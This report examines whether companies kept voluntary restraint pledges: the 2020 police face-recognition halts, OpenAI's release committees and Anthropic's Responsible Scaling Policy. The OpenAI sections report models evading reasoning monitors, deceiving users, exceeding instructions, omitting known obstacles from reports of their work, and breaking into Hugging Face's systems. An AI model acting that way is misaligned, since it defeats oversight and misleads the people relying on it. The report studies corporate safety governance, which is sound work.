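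OpenAI completed the staged release on the terms it had set. It revised its open-ended February decision in May, published the promised six-month review on time, and finished the sequence after the conditions it had described in August gave it no reason to stop. It also published the evidence behind each step, which makes this one of the better-documented pauses. However, nobody outside the company could enforce the plan or had to approve its end, and OpenAI sacrificed little by keeping to it. The company faced criticism and saw others publish larger models first, but it gave up no revenue.

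## The 2020 halts on selling face recognition to police

In June 2020, three companies much larger than OpenAI announced halts on face recognition products they could have kept selling. On Monday 8 June, IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. On Wednesday, Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year. On Thursday, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

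Researchers had already criticised the technology. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft found that IBM's software misclassified the gender of almost 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji later found a similar pattern in Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. Both studies tested gender classification, which is a different task from finding a suspect in a police database. In 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition's face matching, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots.

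Amazon argued in its defence that users should set a sensible threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, had been questioning the company for almost two years. In *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (2020), he complained that Amazon recommended a threshold of 95% but let police forces run the software at its default of 80%.

The politics changed in 2020. In May, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the country. Democrats in Congress proposed a police reform bill that would limit federal officers' use of face recognition and ban it on their body cameras, according to Michigan Public's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology* (2020).

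### What each company said

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made the announcement in a letter to five members of Congress, which the commentary *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reproduces in full. "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software," he wrote, without defining "general purpose". He also wrote that IBM would not condone the use of any technology, including other vendors' face recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of human rights. Peters (2020) reported in The Verge article *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* that IBM would no longer "offer, develop, or research" the technology, but the letter does not mention development or research.

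Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* is two paragraphs long. The company made an exception for organisations that rescue trafficking victims and find missing children, and said it hoped a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules".

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a live video interview that the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft had no such customers at the time. A spokesperson confirmed the statement to VentureBeat but would not add details, according to *Microsoft won’t sell police facial recognition until there’s a national law*.

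The three announcements sounded alike and covered different things:

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Offering its own general-purpose software | Police use of its face recognition | Sales to US police departments |
| Federal agencies | No special mention | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Existing customers | Not mentioned | Apparently covered | None at the time |
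| Resellers | Not mentioned | Apparently covered | Not mentioned |
| End | None stated | After one year | When a suitable national law is in place |

Amazon's halt was stronger than a ban on sales because it covered police "use" of its software. A ban on sales would have let police forces keep using software they already had or got through a reseller. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, confirmed that it would suspend its use of Rekognition, so at least one existing customer lost access.

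But Amazon left much about the halt unclear. Six days after the announcement, Gomez asked whether it covered current contracts and federal bodies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, whether Amazon would keep developing the software, and what it would do if the year ended without a law. In July another congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, sought a commitment that Ring, Amazon's home security subsidiary, would also observe the halt (House Oversight Committee Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi Seeks Commitment from Ring on Facial Recognition Moratorium*, 2020).

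### Amazon and the FBI

Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021, a few weeks before it was due to expire. It gave no explanation, according to Computer Weekly. The ACLU (2021) said the threats from police face recognition were the same as a year earlier.

The halt was still in force in May 2026, when Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, last updated its service terms. Under those terms, it applies only when "police departments" use Rekognition's "face comparison feature" "in connection with criminal investigations", and searches for missing persons are exempt. The original announcement covered "police use" of Amazon's face recognition and exempted only rescue work.

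The narrower wording became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition in Project Tyr. The FBI had bought the software through a third party and planned to customise it to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos it had lawfully acquired. Biometric Update's *FBI trialing Amazon facial biometrics for video processing* reported that the FBI had already begun a trial of Rekognition in early 2018 to sort through video from its investigations.

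Amazon denied breaking its promise. Its spokesman, Duncan Neasham, told FedScoop that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false". He pointed out, fairly, that Rekognition has many features that do not analyse or compare faces, since software can find a gun in a video without recognising anybody. But neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI could use the face comparison feature. Neasham also described the June 2020 halt in the narrower words Amazon adopted later, as if they were the original ones.

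Amazon's terms suggest that it does not regard the FBI as a police department. They set separate rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that compares faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. If the moratorium applied to every such agency, these rules would apply to almost nothing, though Amazon may have written them for after the moratorium ends. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, said that supplying face recognition to the Justice Department would raise serious questions about whether Amazon had "engaged in deception".

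Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, made a more direct accusation in a legal case over his dismissal. He claimed that Amazon had supplied Rekognition to British police, who had run it against millions of mugshots in the Police National Database. Amazon first stressed that the moratorium was voluntary, then denied breaching it, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Nobody had verified Forrest's documents when that article appeared. Papers that the British government released in December 2025 name other companies as suppliers of police face recognition, which makes the claim about the database less likely but does not disprove it.

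### IBM's contract with the Home Office

On 28 June 2023, IBM signed a contract to build a biometric matching system for the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and immigration. The Home Office's award notice (2023) divides the project into five stages. The first two deal with fingerprints, the next two with faces in immigration and passport records, and the fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The ministry first put the value at £65.7m and later corrected it to £54.7m, according to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear*. The contract runs until June 2028, with an option to extend it by three years.

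IBM denied any conflict with its letter. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, told Wilding in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the company still did not offer general-purpose face recognition or support its use for mass surveillance. He said the British system would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. The system could not take in video, which it would need to pick faces out of a crowd.

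IBM's earlier criticism of the technology made this defence harder to make. The British system uses one-to-many matching, which compares one photograph with a whole database. In September 2020, while calling for export controls, IBM had described this as the kind of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling, or other violations". Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many matching was compatible with human rights law. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the contract.

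IBM's defence depends mostly on the words "general purpose". A system built for one ministry is not a product for sale to everyone, but if that exempts it from the promise, IBM could also build a face-matching system for any police force that ordered its own. Krishna's letter had also disappeared from IBM's website. TechSpot traced the removal to early 2022, more than a year before the contract. The removal did not mean IBM had withdrawn the promise, since Mufti went on defending it.

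The algorithm that compares the faces may not be IBM's. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes independent tests of software from Idemia, a specialist biometrics company, for "strategic facial matching". The 2023 notice uses the same phrase for the police work that IBM's platform was to make possible, so IBM is probably supplying the system around Idemia's algorithm. That would make it easier to argue that IBM kept the first sentence of its promise, which concerned "IBM" software, but not the second, in which Krishna also condemned harmful uses of other vendors' technology.

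In March 2026 an MP asked when police forces would get the Idemia algorithm. In a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026), the policing minister replied that the Home Secretary had ordered an inspection of how forces search stored images, including whether these searches had led to wrongful arrests.

### Microsoft's changing terms

Microsoft turned Smith's statement into rules for its customers. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply before using its face recognition services and gave existing customers a year to get approval, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, in force in 2024, prohibited use "by or for a police department in the United States". The words "or for" improved on the 2020 promise by also barring contractors from running the software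 on a department's behalf.

In 2025 Microsoft merged this code with those for its other AI services. The ban on police face recognition now covers all these services, including the generative models Microsoft hosts for OpenAI, but it applies to "a state or local police department". A spokeswoman had used similar words in 2023, so the company may have been clarifying what it had always meant. The ban does not mention federal agencies, which still need Microsoft's approval to identify people by their faces. Another Microsoft page from 2025 keeps the older, broader wording, "U.S. police departments".

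Microsoft has also added a restriction it did not promise in 2020, barring law enforcement anywhere in the world from using its AI services for real-time face recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. It had earlier turned down a California police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

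### Waiting for Congress

Congress never passed the federal law. IBM (2021) supported the police reform bill again in a letter to Congress on 1 March, after its sponsors had reintroduced it, but the bill did not become law. Britain has moved faster. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition. This does not affect Microsoft's promise, which depends on American law.

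Amazon and Microsoft both mentioned legislation when they announced their halts, but Amazon's would have lapsed after a year if Congress did nothing, whereas Microsoft's would continue. In 2021 Amazon removed the end date, which was the only thing that could end its halt automatically. Its current terms do not mention legislation, so it can resume sales whenever it likes. Microsoft's halt still has a condition for ending, but the condition is loose because the company would presumably decide for itself whether a new law was "grounded in human rights".

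A company waiting for a law also has an interest in its contents. The campaign group Fight for the Future argued that Amazon wanted regulation so that its lawyers could help write it. A weak law would allow more sales than a strict one, and would still give the company a respectable reason to return to the market. Smith instead argued for legislation on the grounds that Black Americans would be no safer if responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to take a stand", according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*.

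It is hard to tell whether Smith's fear came true in the United States. Amazon never disclosed how many police forces used Rekognition, and SiliconANGLE (2020) identified only two, in Florida and Oregon. Without a figure from before the halts, nobody can measure how much business moved elsewhere.

The British record is better, and it suggests that police had little need for the big technology companies. Forces ran more than half a million face searches on the national database between 2018 and 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* lists three specialist suppliers to the police and the Home Office: Cognitec, Idemia and NEC. British forces had been able to search the database by face since 2014, so the halts did not create this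 market. Even Axon, which had ruled out face matching on its body cameras in 2019, turned to a specialist when it tried the technology in Edmonton. The halts probably affected which companies supplied the police more than what the police could do.

### Three verdicts

Amazon's halt counts as revised because it remains in the company's terms, but with narrower wording. Amazon honoured the halt for the original year and then openly extended it. Nobody has established that Amazon breached it. If the FBI does compare faces with Rekognition, most people would see that as the "police use" Amazon ruled out in 2020, but Amazon's current wording would not cover it.

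IBM is not known to have sold general-purpose face recognition since 2020, but outsiders cannot establish what it lost by withdrawing the software, so the promise in its letter is untested. The Home Office contract falls outside the narrow wording of that promise. It is much harder to reconcile with the complete exit that The Verge reported, because building a face-matching platform for the police involves developing the technology. If IBM promised a complete exit, it abandoned that promise in 2023.

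Microsoft's promise is also untested, although its ban has lasted more than six years and there is no public evidence of a breach. The company had no American police customers to lose in 2020, and the public cannot tell how many it has turned away since. A large order from a federal agency would test the promise better, and Microsoft could accept one without breaking its current ban.

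## OpenAI's release committees, 2022–2026

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company deployed them. OpenAI later added two release committees of its own. The Safety Advisory Group consists of employees who advise management, and the Safety and Security Committee consists of directors who can stop a launch.

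A release committee at OpenAI has to be willing to delay the company's main product, whereas Amazon and Microsoft gave up only a sideline when they stopped selling face recognition to the police.

### The joint board and the test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told the New York Times that June that the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, and that Microsoft had not obtained the joint board's approval. He said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

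Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, and said reviewers had approved its first release based on the model in early 2023. After the newspaper published its report, Microsoft said that some of Bing's results had come from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. OpenAI responded only in general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record.

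Microsoft described the tests as small, but the lapse exposed a weakness in the arrangement. The board could review a model only if somebody submitted it, and Microsoft, which skipped the review, was one of the two companies that ran the board.

### What the directors knew

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, reports that OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. That winter, according to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

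The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner lost her board seat, and in a podcast interview the following May she said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for directors to tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that product safety concerns had not caused it.

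Taylor's reply and Toner's complaint can both be true. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts what he tells it, including what he says about safety approvals. If Toner and Hagey are right, OpenAI's directors needed their own access to safety evidence more than they needed another set of reviewers.

### A group that advises management

OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it published in December 2023. The group's members are senior safety staff from different parts of the company.

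Under the current framework, OpenAI tests whether a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. If a model is rated High or Critical, staff write an internal report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough, and leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. Leadership can also act without waiting for the group. Since 2025 the framework has made the board's Safety and Security Committee responsible for overseeing these decisions.

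The Safety Advisory Group has access to the evidence but no veto, much like Microsoft's Aether committee when it reviewed sensitive uses. OpenAI does not routinely publish the group's recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell how often management has rejected them.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, five months before it published the framework, OpenAI founded a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years. Because the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips, and so should have become easier to keep.

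The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests.

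That August, Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work "across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said all along. The new wording is much easier to satisfy because it could cover the filters and monitoring that ChatGPT needs to be usable, whereas the original announcement concerned research on a problem that did not yet affect any product. OpenAI could argue that the four years do not end until July 2027, but it has not given outsiders the figures needed to check whether it is keeping either version of the pledge.

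### From advice to a veto

On 28 May 2024, two weeks after Sutskever announced his departure, OpenAI set up the first Safety and Security Committee. Altman led it with the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. The committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was responsible for the launches it would examine.

OpenAI corrected both faults in September. Altman left the committee, which gained the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists four members: Zico Kolter, the new chair, who runs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department; D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired army general. Of the directors who dismissed Altman, only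 D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The committee also oversees the safety evaluations of major models, which gives directors a source of information other than Altman. Its members are all OpenAI directors, so it is independent of management but not of the organisation, whereas the members of the Safety Advisory Group all work for the people they advise.

### What the attorneys general added

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a central part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

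The terms of OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general mainly add protection against the company reversing its commitments. If OpenAI abolished the committee or took away its power over releases, the attorney general could go to court to enforce the agreement. By contrast, nobody outside Google could stop it from closing DeepMind's health panel.

The agreements also settle several matters that OpenAI might otherwise have left vague:

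- Decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations.
- Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, but not on the board of the company it controls.
- He may attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

The last of these is the best answer so far to Toner's complaint, because it gives the committee's chair a right to information that earlier directors had to ask Altman for. California's memorandum names only two people, Kolter and Rob Bonta, the attorney general who negotiated it.

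The agreements guarantee the committee's power to stop a launch, but they cannot make it use that power. An attorney general probably could not sue just because the committee approved a model that a more cautious group would have stopped. The committee's other three members in 2025 also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could halt a product also oversaw the business that would sell it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He added that nobody yet knew whether the commitments would change anything inside the company.

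### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

Both of OpenAI's internal committees depend on other people to test the models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The team was responsible for much of the testing. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

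"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, the news site that published Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

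Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether people organised this way still make up a team. OpenAI could keep the team's name but lose some of its benefit. Dangers can combine across subjects. For example, a model that is good at hacking is more worrying if it is also good at hiding what it does. Somebody has to consider these dangers together, and under the new arrangement that appears to be Jain.

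The work itself did continue. Within five weeks of the reported closure, OpenAI gave a model the highest danger rating it had ever assigned.

### Clearing a Critical model

That model was GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release in August because it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

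OpenAI tested the first condition on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. Its experts gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they told Astra to adapt the attack, and this took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours and gave an ordinary user control of the machine.

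Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were less dramatic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used these results as an excuse to avoid the Critical rating, but it gave the rating even though doing so required it to add safeguards both during development and before release.

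OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It had trained the model to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In one set of tests designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added a system that reads the model's reasoning and can halt a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. Four private firms tried to defeat the safeguards and found no weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new ways of getting the model to help with attacks, and then tried to block them.

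These precautions cost money. A spokesperson said OpenAI had delayed Astra by some weeks, partly because of the halt in training after the Hugging Face attack, and only a small group of testers got its full hacking abilities at first. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026).

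OpenAI's safety case relied on monitors to catch misbehaviour, but the company disclosed on the day of the launch that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that Astra had done this under instruction, and that in other tests it broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

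Six days later, when customers already had the model, OpenAI made the system card more honest by spelling out the limits of its tests. It explained which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face attack, and warned that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

### The model that missed the bar

On 9 September, the day of that revision, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing frontier models. He agreed to stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job. Like Kolter, he can observe the company's board but cannot vote.

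Christiano was unusually critical of the industry for a board appointee. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned of a real risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was appointed too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra.

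Less than three weeks later, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jain explained that it had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

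This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's release process can stop a valuable product. OpenAI had called the model state of the art in software engineering, science and several other fields, and it did not wait for an accident before acting. It could not attribute the decision to the risk of hacking alone, because it had already released one model with a Critical rating.

A sceptic could reply that honesty also has commercial value. A business that hands its accounts or code to an AI agent does not want one that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so withholding such a model protects the brand as well as the public. The sacrifice was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol did reach customers, since *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) compares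 that model's prices with its successor's.

OpenAI launched that successor and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a Critical rating for cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with openly admitting the High rating but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

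GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also noticed that the new model was easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and made it refuse more of them before release.

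Leaving out known obstacles looks like a mild form of the deception that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. In the main findings that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Those findings do not show how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard for release, or by how much GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded it. OpenAI may have fixed the problem thoroughly or only just enough.

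### Who made the decisions

| Model | Decision in 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released on 3 September | OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld; confirmed on 28 September | OpenAI, which has not publicly credited a particular body; Jain gave the reasons |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released on 17 November | Probably OpenAI's leadership, by the same procedure as for GPT-6 Astra |

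Only the first decision has a clear public explanation. OpenAI wrote in the system card that an internal report had informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not mention the directors' committee at that point. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra simply to OpenAI.

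The Safety and Security Committee can overrule management by stopping a launch, and in that sense Jordan News is right to describe it as having final authority over releases. But a launch doesn't need the committee's approval. If the committee doesn't object, management's decision stands, and the public cannot tell whether the directors examined the model closely or hardly looked at it. Christiano and Kolter may have insisted on withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, or Jain's staff may have settled the matter before it reached them.

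The committee has never publicly refused a release. In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings were confidential. The two formal requests he disclosed in the Musk lawsuit were for delays. A delay is weaker than a refusal, although the committee may not need to refuse a release if it can keep extending a delay.

The committee has some reason for secrecy, because explaining why a model failed could help attackers or competitors. But it could publish how many models it had reviewed and how many it had delayed without revealing any technical flaws. Meta's Oversight Board publishes far more detail about its own cases.

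### Verdicts

As of December 2026, the Safety and Security Committee counts as "untested". It has kept its powers since September 2024, and its legal position is stronger than when it began, which is rare among the bodies that AI companies have set up. Kolter's testimony suggests that management obeys it. But outsiders do not know what the two delays cost OpenAI, and they cannot connect the committee to the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, the only costly one they know about. If OpenAI disclosed that the committee had ordered that decision, the verdict would change to "kept".

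The Safety Advisory Group is also untested, because it advises management and outsiders can't see whether management follows the advice when doing so is expensive.

Microsoft bypassed the joint board in India, so the board failed its first known test. The board continued to review models, and one lapse is not enough to call the promise abandoned, but there is too little evidence about the board's later work to call the promise kept. It is best treated as untested since then.

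OpenAI abandoned the Superalignment pledge in its original form when it dissolved the team less than a year into the four years it had promised. Altman's broader version of the pledge can't be tested until the company publishes figures. The Preparedness team counts as revised, because OpenAI acknowledges the new reporting lines and still assesses the same dangers. This classification relies partly on OpenAI's own statement that the team exists.

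## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

OpenAI's committees judge each model when it is nearly ready, whereas Anthropic tried to decide in advance when it would pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 without having paused under it.

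### How the first policy worked

The scheme had four steps:

1. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It would do so whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. (Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both multiplies it by nine.)
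2. The results would place a model at an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
3. Each level required its own safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2.
4. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop.

Anthropic printed the central sentence of its promise in bold on the second page. The sentence, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commits Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

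Anthropic's trigger for a pause is much better than anything in OpenAI's Charter, because it depends on tests and safeguards that Anthropic had to describe beforehand. But Anthropic described only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely blank, planning to fill them in once it knew more about models at those levels.

The policy also had an exception under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of the policy, from October 2024. It might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

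### The policy in force

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses on its policy page. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the autonomy tests specified in the policy without first amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, the tests were not designed to leave the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective compute.

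Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably more dangerous, and the lapses do look minor. But it responded by relaxing two of the rules it had failed to follow. In the new version, it doubled the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with an informal estimate. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably.

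The promise faced a more serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model would help people with little training to make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them. It did the work on time and at what it later called a reasonable cost, so it did not need to pause.

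Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, shortly before the safeguards went live, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic said that the danger came from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected it. Mowshowitz reads this as Anthropic changing the requirements "when inconvenient". Anthropic's reasoning may be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no release depended on the change.

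In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The gap must have opened while the promise to pause was still in force. Anthropic could hardly have paused over a failure it had not noticed, and any promise has this weakness if only the company can observe its trigger.

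The last case concerned AI that does AI research. Under the 2025 versions of the policy, a model that could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and abolished the threshold two weeks later.

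### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models went into the second group, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

| | Policy of 2023 | Version 3.0 |
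|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would delay | Its safeguards fell short of a model's level | It has a clear lead, or its rivals are demonstrably safer |
| Which models could cause a delay | Any that needed safeguards Anthropic did not have | Only "highly capable" ones |
| Part played by rivals | An exception for emergencies | A condition of every promised delay |
| What would end the delay | Adequate safeguards | Adequate safeguards, or the loss of Anthropic's lead |
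| Stronger security for later models | Required by higher safety levels | Recommended to the industry |

In February 2026, "highly capable" meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

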